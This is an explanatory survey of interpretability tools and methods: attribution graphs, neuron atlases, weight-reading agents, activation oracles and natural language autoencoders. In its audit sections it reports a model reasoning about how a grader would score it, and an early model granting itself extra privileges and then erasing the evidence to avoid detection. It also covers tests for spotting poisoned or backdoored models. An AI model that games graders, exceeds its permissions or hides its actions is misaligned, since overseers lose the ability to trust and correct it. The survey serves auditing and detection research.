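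Neuronpedia provides the computing power, the dictionary and compatible software, but users still have to interpret the graph. For help with this, Neuronpedia lists a two-part video course, *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*, hosted by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire. The demonstration of Gemma Scope 2, by McDougall and colleagues, covers safety-related features in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model. It includes a recommendation that newcomers start with the easier demonstration for the original Gemma Scope.

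On Neuronpedia, users can make graphs for far fewer models than they can browse. At first, the site offered graphs on demand only for Gemma 2 2B. It later added Qwen3 4B, and in January 2026 Neuronpedia reported that it had added Gemma 3.

*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced another kind of graph for Qwen3 1.7B. It uses a method from OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, that also breaks attention into features. A user can click an attention feature and see which features at the two positions contributed to the connection. Ordinary attribution graphs can't show this, which is an important gap, but the new graphs fill it only for a small model so far.

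### Who uses Neuronpedia

About two weeks after the graph tool's launch, Lin reported that users had made almost 5,000 graphs. The site had recently set a record of 100,000 API calls in a day. These figures show that people use the site, but not whether those people come from outside the field. One researcher's program could easily make thousands of calls.

Lin and colleagues feature a tool by Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning. The tool searches attribution graphs for small recurring patterns of connections, a technique from systems biology. They also feature Zach Goldfine, who built software for replicating published studies while still taking a course in interpretability. He used it for a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts, on six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

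So newcomers with technical skills can do useful work with these tools. There is much less evidence that a doctor or a lawyer could, since both Kenney and Goldfine can program. The field is also hard to follow. In September 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* called it more intimidating than ever because of the jargon, and its author compiled a list of techniques partly to remember them.

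### Looking up and pushing individual neurons

Other websites are useful for a quick look at a model's own neurons. An early one accompanies *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons*, a dataset with 32 texts of 64 tokens each for every one of the model's 458,752 neurons. Each text strongly activates the neuron at its middle token. A user can read these examples without loading the model, but must work out what they have in common. All the texts come from educational web pages, so a neuron that matters mainly in casual conversation might seem to have a different role. The neuron fires strongly in every text, so the texts also can't show where a proposed description would wrongly predict firing.

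Goodfire links to a neuron atlas from its November paper on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so readers can explore neurons online without needing 70 GB of memory for the model. Tigges and colleagues could describe strong firings more precisely than weak ones, so anyone using descriptions like those in the paper needs to know how strongly a neuron fires on their text. The atlas is too new for good evidence on whether people outside the field use it.

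Visitors to the Neuron Persona Library's website can search the answers Qwen3-8B gives to "Who are you?" when each neuron is pushed up or down. They can also look up a neuron by its layer and number.

The model claimed a new identity in 34,220 replies and went off topic in another 35,074, so pushing a neuron was about as likely to produce an off-topic answer as a persona. The library also covers other models, including talkie, which normally answers as a person of its time. The library's creators count a talkie reply as normal when it claims to be an ordinary person, because whether a reply is strange depends on what the model usually does.

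If pushing a neuron makes a persona appear, that doesn't show that the neuron's normal role is to produce that persona. The neuron may be inactive whenever a user asks "Who are you?" Pushing it far outside its usual range also weakens everything else in the residual stream, because the model rescales the stream before using it.

Suppose the stream has length 100 and the neuron normally adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it. After the sum is rescaled to length 1, the neuron's part is about 0.05 and the rest is almost 1. If an experimenter pushes the neuron until it adds a vector of length 200, its part becomes 0.89 and the rest shrinks to 0.45. Later layers then receive a mixture that might never occur in normal use.

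The neuron behind the smallpox persona may still have something to do with viruses. To find out, a user would need to look at the texts that naturally activate it and raise its activation no higher than it gets on those texts. It would also help to push the model equally hard in random directions. If that produced nearly as many personas, most of the personas would reveal little about the particular neurons.

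### Running the tools in Python

Users who write a little code can choose prompts and interventions that a website doesn't offer. The circuit-tracer library from Hanna and colleagues has a tutorial on Google Colab, which runs Python on Google's computers through a browser. Colab's free GPU has enough memory for Gemma 2 2B, so a beginner who knows some Python doesn't need special hardware.

In a typical run, the user names a model and a set of transcoders and provides a prompt. By default, the library traces the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller set accounts for 95% of the probability. It then prunes the resulting graph and opens it in an interface like Neuronpedia's. To intervene, the user specifies a feature's layer, number, position in the prompt and new activation.

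Hanna and colleagues demonstrate this with the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which Gemma 2 2B normally continues with "baloncesto en la NBA". They found a group of Spanish features and set them to −2 times their usual values while the model generated text. The continuation became "basket for the Boston Celtics". They expected a switch to English if these features help choose the language. But Jordan never played for the Celtics, so the intervention may have changed more than the language. This is also only one sampled continuation, and generating 20 with the intervention and 20 without would make its effects easier to judge.

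Hanna and colleagues' package now supports more models. Its page lists transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-OSS 20B, five sizes of Qwen3 and all the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters. With Gemma Scope 2, users don't have to train their own dictionary for the largest Gemma 3 model, but they still need a computer that can run it. Gemma 3 models also require the library's slower NNsight option.

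Shared code saves users from writing their own, but a bug in it can affect many people at once. In January 2026, Decode Research fixed a bug affecting skip transcoders, which have an extra connection directly from input to output. The software had left out this connection when calculating error nodes. If the real output were 10, the features supplied 7 and the skip connection supplied 2, the error should be 1, but the old code would give 3. As a result, some graphs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 made the models look less well explained than they were. When comparing graphs, it helps to record which version of the software made each one.

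A later version stops with an error if a prompt for a Gemma 3 chat model lacks the marker that opens the user's turn. Without that marker, a user could end up studying how the model handles a badly formatted conversation.

TransformerLens, which circuit-tracer uses by default, is better suited to questions about individual neurons and attention heads. Users can record any activation, replace it and run the rest of the model. One beginner's project, *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, took about 20 hours over eight days with TransformerLens and Gemma 2 2B. Its author was applying to a training programme in the field, so the project shows what a motivated beginner can do rather than a casual user.

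*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) notes that TransformerLens also automatically folds parts of the rescaling step into nearby weights when it loads a model. Suppose the model multiplies 0.5 by 2, and the next layer multiplies the result by 3, giving 3. TransformerLens can combine the two steps into a single multiplication by 6. The output is the same, but the intermediate value of 1 no longer appears. A dictionary trained on the original intermediate values would then produce the wrong activations without any error message.

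SAELens is mainly for training sparse autoencoders. It removes much of the programming, but users still need the computing resources to collect activations, and judging the result is still difficult. Lin and colleagues describe a benchmark in SAELens with 16,000 artificial features. Users can check how many of the true features an autoencoder recovers, as with the artificial data that Korznikov and colleagues used. A design that does well on the benchmark could still do badly on real activations if those are organised differently.

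### Running experiments on a remote cluster

NNsight is a library for examining and changing the activations of language models. Its developers also run the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which lets researchers experiment on open models too large for their own computers. The user writes the experiment in Python and sends it to NDIF, whose servers run the model, make the requested changes and return the results.

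For Llama 3.3 70B, this avoids needing about 140 GB of memory for the weights alone. It still helps to plan what the server sends back. The model has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, according to Meta's published dimensions. At two bytes per number, recording the stream after every layer takes about 1.3 MB per token, or 2.6 GB for a 2,000-token conversation. If the user only wants the difference between two average activations at one layer, the server can calculate it and send back 16 KB.

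NDIF solves the memory problem, but users still have to write code and interpret the results, and they can study only the models it hosts. They also have to send their prompts to someone else's computer. A hospital might accept this for invented medical questions but not for patient records. The same caution applies to Neuronpedia.

Most of the evidence that people use NNsight comes from within the field. Neuronpedia uses it to run several models, including Llama 3.3 70B. When Hanna and colleagues published their library, they planned to let people trace circuits on NDIF's servers as well. That would be especially useful for Gemma 3 27B, because its transcoders are public but few newcomers have a GPU large enough to run the model.

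The hosted tools that Goodfire closed had also covered Llama 3.3 70B, according to the company's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. But Neuronpedia still listed Goodfire's dictionary for that model in November. Publishing a dictionary makes it easier for others to keep it available if its makers lose interest.

| Tool | Models covered | Code needed | Questions it can help answer | Built-in checks |
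|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 70 million to at least 70 billion parameters, but graphs for far fewer models | None | What activates this feature? What led to this answer? | Testing new text, steering |
| Goodfire's neuron atlas | Accompanies a paper on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | None | What might this neuron do? | Tests of descriptions in the paper |
| Neuron Persona Library | Qwen3-8B and several others | None | How does pushing this neuron change one answer? | Full replies to compare |
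| circuit-tracer | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | A few lines | What led to this answer? | Error nodes, interventions |
| TransformerLens | Common open models that fit on the user's computer | Some Python | What happens if this neuron or attention head changes? | Interventions the user designs |
| SAELens | Open models whose activations the user can record | Some Python | What features does a dictionary learn? | Benchmark with known features |
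| NNsight with NDIF | Models on NDIF's servers | Some Python | What happens inside a model too large for the user's computer? | Interventions the user designs |

### Trusting an automatic label

A user who trusts a wrong label can get a wrong answer even when the software works correctly. Neuronpedia has displayed the label "clamping" for a feature of Qwen3-32B alongside the message "No Known Activations". The page also gave a firing rate of 0.015% and a sample of 16,384 texts of 128 tokens each. If the rate comes from that sample, the feature fired on about 300 tokens, so the missing examples may be a display problem. Without examples, though, a user has no good reason to believe the label. The output tokens the feature promotes, including fragments such as "alore" and "inator", don't suggest clamping either.

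Examples can mislead too if they include only the strongest activations. Astral Codex Ten describes how a feature that seemed to mean "God" could also activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection at all. Someone using it to count religious conversations would count too many. *NeuronScope* (2026) reports a related problem with neurons. Methods that write a description in a single pass struggle when a neuron responds to several concepts. *NeuronScope* instead uses several AI agents to separate the neuron's activations into groups and revise the description of each group.

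### Generalising from a small model

Small models are especially attractive to people using free tools because they fit on a free GPU, but findings from them may not hold for larger models. A student might find that Gemma 2 2B, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, identifies Texas before it answers "Austin". A larger model may have memorised the answer because the question appeared often in its training data, or it may both recall the answer and work it out through Texas, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

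If bigger models learn narrower neurons, as Cammarata says in the passages thezvi quotes, one neuron for a broad topic in a small model may correspond to many specialised neurons in a large one. A student who found that pushing the small model's neuron controlled the whole topic could overestimate how easy the large model would be to control.

The student could test some of this with few resources by using the Qwen3 transcoders, which cover five models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They could trace the same questions in each model and see whether the route through the state becomes more or less important as size increases. A steady trend would be better evidence about larger Qwen3 models than a result from one size, but still weak evidence about a frontier model, which might have a different architecture and training.

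### Reading a pruned graph as complete

Pruning can remove a route that the model really uses. Suppose six nodes account for 40%, 25%, 12%, 8%, 8% and 7% of the influence on "Austin", and the 12% node belongs to a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. A threshold of 80%, circuit-tracer's default for nodes, keeps the first four nodes, including the one in the shortcut. A threshold of 60% keeps only the first two, and a user could wrongly conclude from the smaller graph that the model had no shortcut. Hanna and colleagues' link to their Dallas graph sets the threshold to 60%, which is sensible for a demonstration but removes too much to support a claim that a route doesn't exist.

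Pruning less doesn't necessarily bring everything back, because Hanna and colleagues also set a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes. If 250 features are active at each token, a prompt reaches this limit after 30 tokens, and for longer prompts the software leaves features out before pruning begins. A user who wants to know whether a long conversation contains any sign of deception should therefore check the limit as well as the threshold. Attribution graphs always leave out inactive features, whatever the settings.

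## Using AI agents and plain-language readers of activations

Users of hosted tools still have to label the nodes in a graph, group them and decide what to test next. Language models can take over some of this work in two ways. An agent can propose a hypothesis, write the code for an experiment, intervene on the model being studied and revise the hypothesis, as an analyst would. Researchers can also train a model to turn activations directly into text that anyone can read. Other people can check the agent's code and measurements, but the trained model gives them only text, which may be fluent and wrong.

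### Agents that run experiments

MIT researchers introduced an early research agent, MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent), in 2024. It studied units in image models by finding or generating pictures, measuring how the units responded, and editing the pictures to test its guesses. An agent like this could have tested the cat-and-car neuron on V-shaped objects that were neither cats nor cars. Goodfire's agents also ran experiments on the neurons they described for the company's November paper.

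### Labelling attribution graphs

Grouping the nodes of an attribution graph takes a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave the job to GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The model first describes each feature, using five texts that activate it and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, using the prompt and the traced model's three most likely answers as context. Finally, it sorts the remaining features, 50 at a time, merges groups that mean the same thing and drops irrelevant ones.

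They compared the results with 15 hand-annotated graphs of Gemma 2 2B. A language model described each group, and a judge model used the description in two tests. In the first, the judge had to pick out the group's feature from ten feature descriptions. In the second, it had to identify which five of ten texts activated the group.

| Who made the groups | Right feature out of 10 | Right texts out of 10 |
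|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

So the automatic groups are at least as coherent as the human ones. But the first column may be unfair to the human analysts, because the nine wrong options came from features that nobody had grouped. If an analyst grouped three Texas features and left out a fourth, the judge could pick the fourth and be marked wrong. The tests also replaced the analysts' own labels with automatic ones, so they compared only the groupings. A coherent group of features might also have little to do with the answer.

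A test on 100 questions like the Dallas one is more informative because the intermediate step is known. GPT-5 mini produced a group for the right state or country on 97 of them. Patel and colleagues checked the other three by hand and found that GPT-5 mini had missed the relevant features on two, while the pruned graph didn't contain any on the third. Suppressing the groups it found made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely, even on questions that Gemma had got wrong.

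Automated annotation is cheap enough that researchers can search many graphs for interesting ones. A heavily pruned graph costs about 5 cents to annotate, and one with about 585 features costs about 60 cents. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, which would cost about $50 at 5 cents each. Annotating them by hand would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Another model rated how interesting the graphs were, and the researchers read the top ten and found two worth reporting. In one, Gemma was completing a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North". Features for rivers were active although the text didn't mention water. Gemma's next word was "Fork", and it went on to write "of the Flathead River".

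The program does worse on arithmetic, where its labels are too coarse to capture the structure researchers already know about. It ignores which layer and word each feature belongs to, as well as the connections between features. *ADAG* (2026), from Arora and colleagues, uses some of this information. It describes a group by the prompt words that drive it and the outputs it contributes to, then tests the description with a simulator, much as OpenAI did for neurons in 2023. For the sum 36 + 59, this could help distinguish a group that depends on the 6 from one that depends on the 36, even if similar texts activate both.

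### An agent that corrects the model

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez's research agenda at the University of Oxford, proposes an agent that would explain a model's outputs and edit the model when a user finds a problem. In one example, a family doctor asks a diagnostic model why it suggested a condition. The agent would choose suitable interpretability tools, find which features led to the suggestion, and explain it in medical terms. If the doctor spotted a bad assumption, the agent would compare ways of editing the model, permanently apply the least damaging one, and check for side effects.

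Barez would judge an explanation by whether it helps experts catch errors, not by whether they find it convincing. This is a good standard, since a persuasive explanation of a wrong diagnosis is worse than none. The system doesn't exist yet, and one of the agenda's examples shows how it could go wrong. A patient who has just taken a long flight has a cough and feels out of breath, and the model suggests a lung infection. The agent reports that the model has neglected jet lag and offers to steer it towards that explanation. But jet lag doesn't make people breathless. Breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lung, which is an emergency. The doctor wouldn't have learned this from an accurate report of which features were active, and a permanent edit towards jet lag could harm later patients.

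### Reading and editing another network's weights

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could work directly on other networks' weights. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarises their eight experiments. The researchers gave Astra the weights of small networks as rows of numbers and asked what the networks did. Without tools, it named the game each of four networks had learned to play.

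In one experiment, Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba, to reduce how often it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Astra traced the repetition to one direction that the MLP blocks in layers 15 and 19 write to the residual stream. It subtracted this direction from the output vectors of 64 neurons in each layer, which changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The share of answers that reached the limit fell from 93% to a third, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

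The edit let the model finish answers it could already work out, rather than teaching it any maths. Astra also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops, but no edit helped. For the repair, Astra relied on more than the weights, since it could also write Python and test its ideas on 50 rounds of practice problems.

Kundu repeated the repair with Claude Opus 5.5 and got an even larger gain, from 6.7% to 58.1%. Claude edited the model's output instead of removing an internal direction. Part of its edit scaled down the final vector, which shrinks all the logits together. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first gets 88% of the probability between them. Halving both logits lowers its share to 73%, so a model that is about to repeat itself is more likely to try something else. This has the same effect as raising the temperature, a setting that any user of the model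 can change. Scaling alone brought the score to about 21%. Claude got the rest of the gain by adjusting the logits of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning.

Both edits worked because the model's main problem was looping. But such different edits can stop the loops, so the higher score doesn't show that Astra found their only cause, or even the best place to intervene.

### What the replications support

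A team at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, began checking the MIT results the day after they appeared. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports on their three-day sprint. The team confirmed that Astra can name the game-playing networks, with 12 correct answers out of 12. They also confirmed that its accuracy falls to chance when the weights are shuffled, which shows that it does use the weights.

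Most of the information the LLM uses is in the first layer, though. The networks take a 10 × 10 grid as input, and the prompt labels the inputs that stand for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. An input that is never active during training gets no updates, so its weights stay near their small starting values. The size of the first-layer weights therefore roughly shows where things appear in the game, and a person who plots them as a heatmap can see the paddle in Breakout or the maze in Pac-Man. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) also notes that the labels in the prompt help, and describes the LLM's reading of the weights as "local arithmetic plus priors".

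Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three more games. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that otherwise does nothing. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in every run, but described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another game, an asteroid has to dodge bullets from the spaceship it is falling towards. Astra described the layout well but missed that the ship fires the bullets, and called the game Frogger. These are serious omissions, because someone auditing a network needs to know what it does.

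The result looks much better for a network that Astra wrote itself to play Breakout. Two AI agents translated this network into Python without running it, and their programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations tested. But Astra had designed the network like a program. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, whereas ordinary training leaves nearly all weights nonzero. An agent that can translate such a network into code may be unable to translate a trained one.

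The team also tested whether Astra could read language models' weights, without running any code, and find the one someone had tampered with. In each test, it chose between two models or two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour.

| What Astra had to find | Correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 5 |
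| Model poisoned at the end of training | 7 of 10 | 5 |
| Adapter that makes a model lie or run scams | 23 of 32 | 16 |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32, then 17 of 32 with more reasoning | 16 |

Random guessing would get at least 7 out of 10 about 17% of the time, so the second row is weak evidence. It would get at least 23 out of 32 only about 1% of the time, but those 32 tests reused the same four adapters, so they don't show much about how Astra would do on others. Astra never identified the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It also had the information that one of the two was bad, which an auditor in a real investigation would not have.

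*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several models on 42 tasks of this kind. The best agents could read small networks and write working game players, but they could not yet repair language models reliably enough to pass, nor could they tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. An unsupervised agent that can't recognise an impossible request may keep changing weights in search of a solution.

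### Activation oracles and concept decoders

A trained reader receives the activations that a model produced on a particular text, rather than designing experiments or inspecting weights.

An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and a question in ordinary English. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that researchers train these oracles on questions whose answers they know from the text that produced the activations. For example, they might record an activation from "Ann lives in Dallas", ask the oracle which city the text mentions, and reward it for answering "Dallas". According to Barez, Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles on about a million examples, and the oracles also work on finetuned versions of the model whose activations they were trained on.

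A weakness of this training is that its answers come from the text, while users care most about what the model represents without having been told. Researchers therefore hide facts in a model and test whether readers can find them. For example, they finetune a model to play taboo, in which it gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The reader then has to name the word from the model's activations on a prompt that doesn't contain it.

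Transluce's predictive concept decoder uses an encoder to reduce a model's activations to 16 concepts from a learned list, and a decoder to predict the model's behaviour from those concepts alone. It is trained to make accurate predictions on about 100 million tokens of web text. A user can see which concepts an answer depended on and look for any that don't belong. However, the decoder is also a language model, so it can draw on its own knowledge. Given the concepts "Texas" and "capital city", it can answer "Austin" even if the model under study hasn't reached that answer.

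For both kinds of reader, the right baseline is a language model that gets the same prompt without any activations. Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026 and found that several activation-based methods were no better than reading the transcript at telling whether a change to a prompt would change what a model did.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues) introduced Anthropic's method, which doesn't need questions with known answers. It uses two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a passage of text, and the other, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from that text alone. Researchers can't check directly whether a description is right, so they count it as good if it leads to an accurate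 reconstruction (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*).

For example, suppose the activation is (3, 4). If the verbalizer writes "a city", the reconstructor might guess (1, 2), for a squared error of 2² + 2² = 8. If it writes "a city in Texas", the guess might be (3, 3), for an error of 1. Training rewards the second description. No one has to label Texas as important, so the descriptions can include things that the researchers hadn't thought to ask about.

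Anthropic uses these readers, called NLAs for short, to audit models before release. While training Claude Opus 4.8, it used NLAs to find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about how a grader would score it, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned grading. In another case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gave itself extra privileges on a computer system and then removed the evidence. The NLA output described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Outsiders can't repeat either analysis, but they can try NLAs for several open models on Neuronpedia.

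Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests with known answers. They trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on Qwen3-8B and looked for facts that the model picks up but can't easily report: the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked Qwen for each fact in 32 different wordings, giving it either the document or only NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from it. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost every wording.

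This is good evidence that the descriptions contain something Qwen can't get by reading the text. The verbalizer started as a copy of Qwen, so general knowledge that Qwen lacks can't easily explain the result. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than either version of Qwen when it just read the documents. A stronger model is therefore a better tool for identifying an author's native language, while the NLA is useful for finding out what information Qwen has represented internally.

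Another test came closer to a real investigation. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option 30 times in a row, and then marked a wrong one. When Qwen got the last question wrong, Bazzani and Mossing asked it again without the square to find out whether the square had misled it. A judge then tried to tell from the NLA's description whether it had. None of their changes to the method improved results on this test, and neither did training beyond the first 100 rounds. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances, which would also explain the result from Karvonen and colleagues.

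More training can make NLAs worse for auditing. On two tests, one about the techniques Qwen used for maths problems and the other about when a book was written, scores rose early and then fell, while the reconstructions kept improving. This is probably because training rewards whatever helps rebuild the activation. For example, a description that repeated the original text word for word might work very well for reconstruction but be useless to an auditor.

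### When the explanation comes from the explainer

A reader may also describe things that aren't in the activations. For an activation recorded at "Dallas", it might write "a city in Texas, whose capital is Austin". The model may have represented only Dallas at that point, and the reader could have added the rest from general knowledge of geography. The reconstructor doesn't necessarily penalise this, because it can learn to rebuild the activation from "Dallas" and ignore everything else. A user would see the intermediate step, Texas, stated in plain English, whereas Lindsey and colleagues had to swap Texas for California to establish it.

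An explanation can also sound convincing because it draws on the prompt. An activation carries a lot of information about the words that produced it, so a reader can recover some of those words and then output what anyone could infer from them. If a prompt describes an employee hiding money and the reader outputs "thinking about concealment", the user has learned about the prompt and perhaps nothing about the model's intentions. With activation oracles, the user's question can also suggest the answer, as "Is the model trying to deceive someone?" suggests a yes.

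Researchers agree that such confabulation is common in NLAs. *From Correlation to Cause* notes that NLAs make false claims about the original text at a rate that doesn't fall with training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increase with training, even as the explanations become more useful for predicting behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a description can contain enough clues to pick out the right activation without explaining what the model did with it.

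Chen attributes part of the problem to the reconstructor having to guess a single activation, although a description usually fits many. For example, with one description, the activation might be equally likely to be −1 or 1. With another, it might be 0 three-quarters of the time, and otherwise −2 or 2 with equal probability. In both cases, the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so training scores the two descriptions equally. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, predicts the whole range of activations that fit a description. In tests on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, it kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of confabulation.

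Bazzani and Mossing took a more direct approach, using a judge model in the last 50 rounds of training to reward claims it could verify from the text and penalise false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate. When they used the judge from the start, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is hard to prove false.

The judge can check only claims about the text. It has no passage to compare with a claim about the model, such as the claim that Mythos was trying to avoid detection. An NLA that has learned to quote its source correctly may be slightly more reliable on such claims, but it has not been trained to get them right.

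### Controls for confabulation

The simplest way to test whether an explanation depends on the activations is to remove them. If a model given only the prompt produces the same explanation, the activations added nothing. Another test is to replace them with activations from an unrelated text and see if the answer changes. Suppose an oracle reports deception in 80 out of 100 dishonest conversations. If it still reports deception in 75 of them when the activations come from recipes, nearly all of its success comes from the question or from a bias toward that answer.

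Studies of weight reading use shuffled weights for the same purpose. In the Turing tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" for seven out of eight shuffled networks, typically with 80% confidence. Kundu also included ten networks that had never been trained, and Claude correctly called all of them untrained. But it still guessed about trained ones. When Kundu asked which language three small models had learned, Claude answered "English" all 15 times, though one had learned Python and another Japanese in Roman letters.

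The same experiment shows why an answer can be partly a reading of the network and partly a guess. Claude's list of the attention heads that copy earlier text included the right one in all 15 runs, because it could calculate this from the weights. It had no reliable way to calculate the language, so it guessed the most likely one. With networks that play Atari games, it correctly found which bytes of the console's memory mattered most to the network, then recognised some of the games because it remembered what those bytes stand for.

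Researchers can better test whether a reader recovers information beyond the prompt by giving the same prompt to different models. Swapping activations doesn't show this, since different prompts leave different traces in the activations. For example, researchers could train one model to keep the secret "ship" and another to keep the secret "moon". If a reader outputs "ship" for the first and "moon" for the second when both get the same prompt, it must be using the activations. Bazzani and Mossing also added directions for 58 concepts to Qwen's activations and checked whether the NLA's output mentioned them. The NLA couldn't have inferred these concepts from the prompt either, but added concepts may be easier to detect than ones that arise naturally.

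Even a reader that passes all these tests shows only that the information is present in the activations. Researchers still need to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses that information.

### The work that remains and what it costs

With these tools, people spend less time labelling and coding, and more time designing tests that can fail. Kundu's study illustrates how difficult this is. He wanted Claude to identify control tasks from the weights of small networks without clues from their shape, so he padded every network to eight inputs and four outputs, which is also the shape of a well-known task, LunarLander. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 out of 28 attempts, with high confidence even when it was wrong. Kundu recognised his mistake because he knew the task. A beginner who had tested only the LunarLander network would have recorded seven correct answers out of seven.

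He also had trouble with automatic scoring. In a test on networks that draw circles, squares or triangles, a program compared Claude's drawings with the three shapes and marked all 15 correct, including a drawing of the digit 3. The rules of some tests forbade running the network, so he had to read the suspicious parts of Claude's code by hand to see whether it had cheated. Goworek and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their study of Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra. The two models wrote most of the study's code, and no independent reviewer has checked it.

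The computing for such studies can be cheap. Kundu's ten experiments took 193 runs and cost $83.38 in Claude fees, including $8.48 to repair Qwen. He also needed a high-end laptop, and a data-centre GPU to generate Qwen's answers. But reading weights as text becomes impractical as networks grow. Each weight takes about 2.6 tokens in the most compact format he used, so a network with 13,586 weights costs about 14 cents to read at $4 per million tokens. At the same rate, Qwen3.5-0.8B would require 2.1 billion tokens and cost about $8,400, and no current model could take in that much text at once. For language models of this size or larger, an agent has to write code that picks out the parts it needs.

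NLAs also take a lot of compute to run. The verbalizer is as large as the model it describes, and it writes a passage of text for each activation. If each description is 100 tokens long, covering every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating a million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging activations over a stretch of text. With stretches of 64 tokens, the same conversation needs only 157 descriptions. Averaging worked well for spotting invented facts, because the signs of invention lasted as long as the model kept inventing. It worked badly for secret words, which showed up mostly at the start of an answer, so averaging obscured them. An auditor therefore needs some idea of how long a signal will last before choosing the length of the stretch.

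## Checking an explanation without being a specialist

Managers, auditors and journalists usually receive an interpretability result as a few sentences or a small diagram that a researcher or an AI agent has condensed from something much larger. They rarely learn what was left out.

### What shortening costs

Explaining more of a model's computation takes more parts, but a lay reader can follow only a few. How much a short explanation loses depends on how evenly the computation is spread across the model's units. Suppose one unit supplies half of what produces an answer, the next supplies a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. A diagram of the first ten units then covers 99.9% of the total. If 1,000 units supply 0.1% each, a diagram of ten units covers 1%.

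Published circuits lie between these extremes. When Ameisen and colleagues pruned their acronym graph, they lost about ten times as much coverage per node removed in going from 55 nodes to 27 as in going from 236 to 137. Making a diagram small enough for a slide usually means pruning in the range where each removed node loses much more coverage.

A short explanation leaves out little when the reader's question is narrow and a few units produce most of the behavior. Arora and colleagues traced the choice of verb to about 200 neurons. A list of those neurons would fit on a few pages, but a diagram of the roughly 100,000 connections they kept among the most important neurons would not. For text in general, inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons at each token, which is too many for a readable diagram.

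Grouping features into supernodes also shortens an explanation, but a grouping that works for one question may not work for another. If one of six features grouped as "Texas" responds mainly to the Dallas Cowboys, the grouping still works for a question about state capitals, but it could mislead someone who uses the same diagram to predict how the model handles American football.

### Better units and better interfaces

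Some researchers think this trade-off is mild because much of an explanation's length comes from a poor choice of parts. The best evidence comes from Arora and colleagues, who made circuits about a hundred times smaller for the same model and task by switching to neuron activations. About 99% of the units in the larger circuits were therefore there only because of how researchers had divided up the model. The advantage also held without matched pairs of sentences, which researchers often lack for messier behaviour. But these experiments only covered verbs, and nobody knows whether a better choice of parts would shrink an explanation of deception as much.

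A good interface can also hide detail while keeping it available. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application that runs three kinds of analysis, including circuit tracing, on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. A second model generates a plain-language explanation from each chart, and users can click through to individual features.

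Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 computer science undergraduates, who answered three multiple-choice questions about each of its three pages. Novices got 95% right and the most experienced users got 100%. Users also rated the circuit page above the page with a heatmap of which input words mattered, although circuits are more complicated, which suggests that a good interface matters more than a simple analysis.

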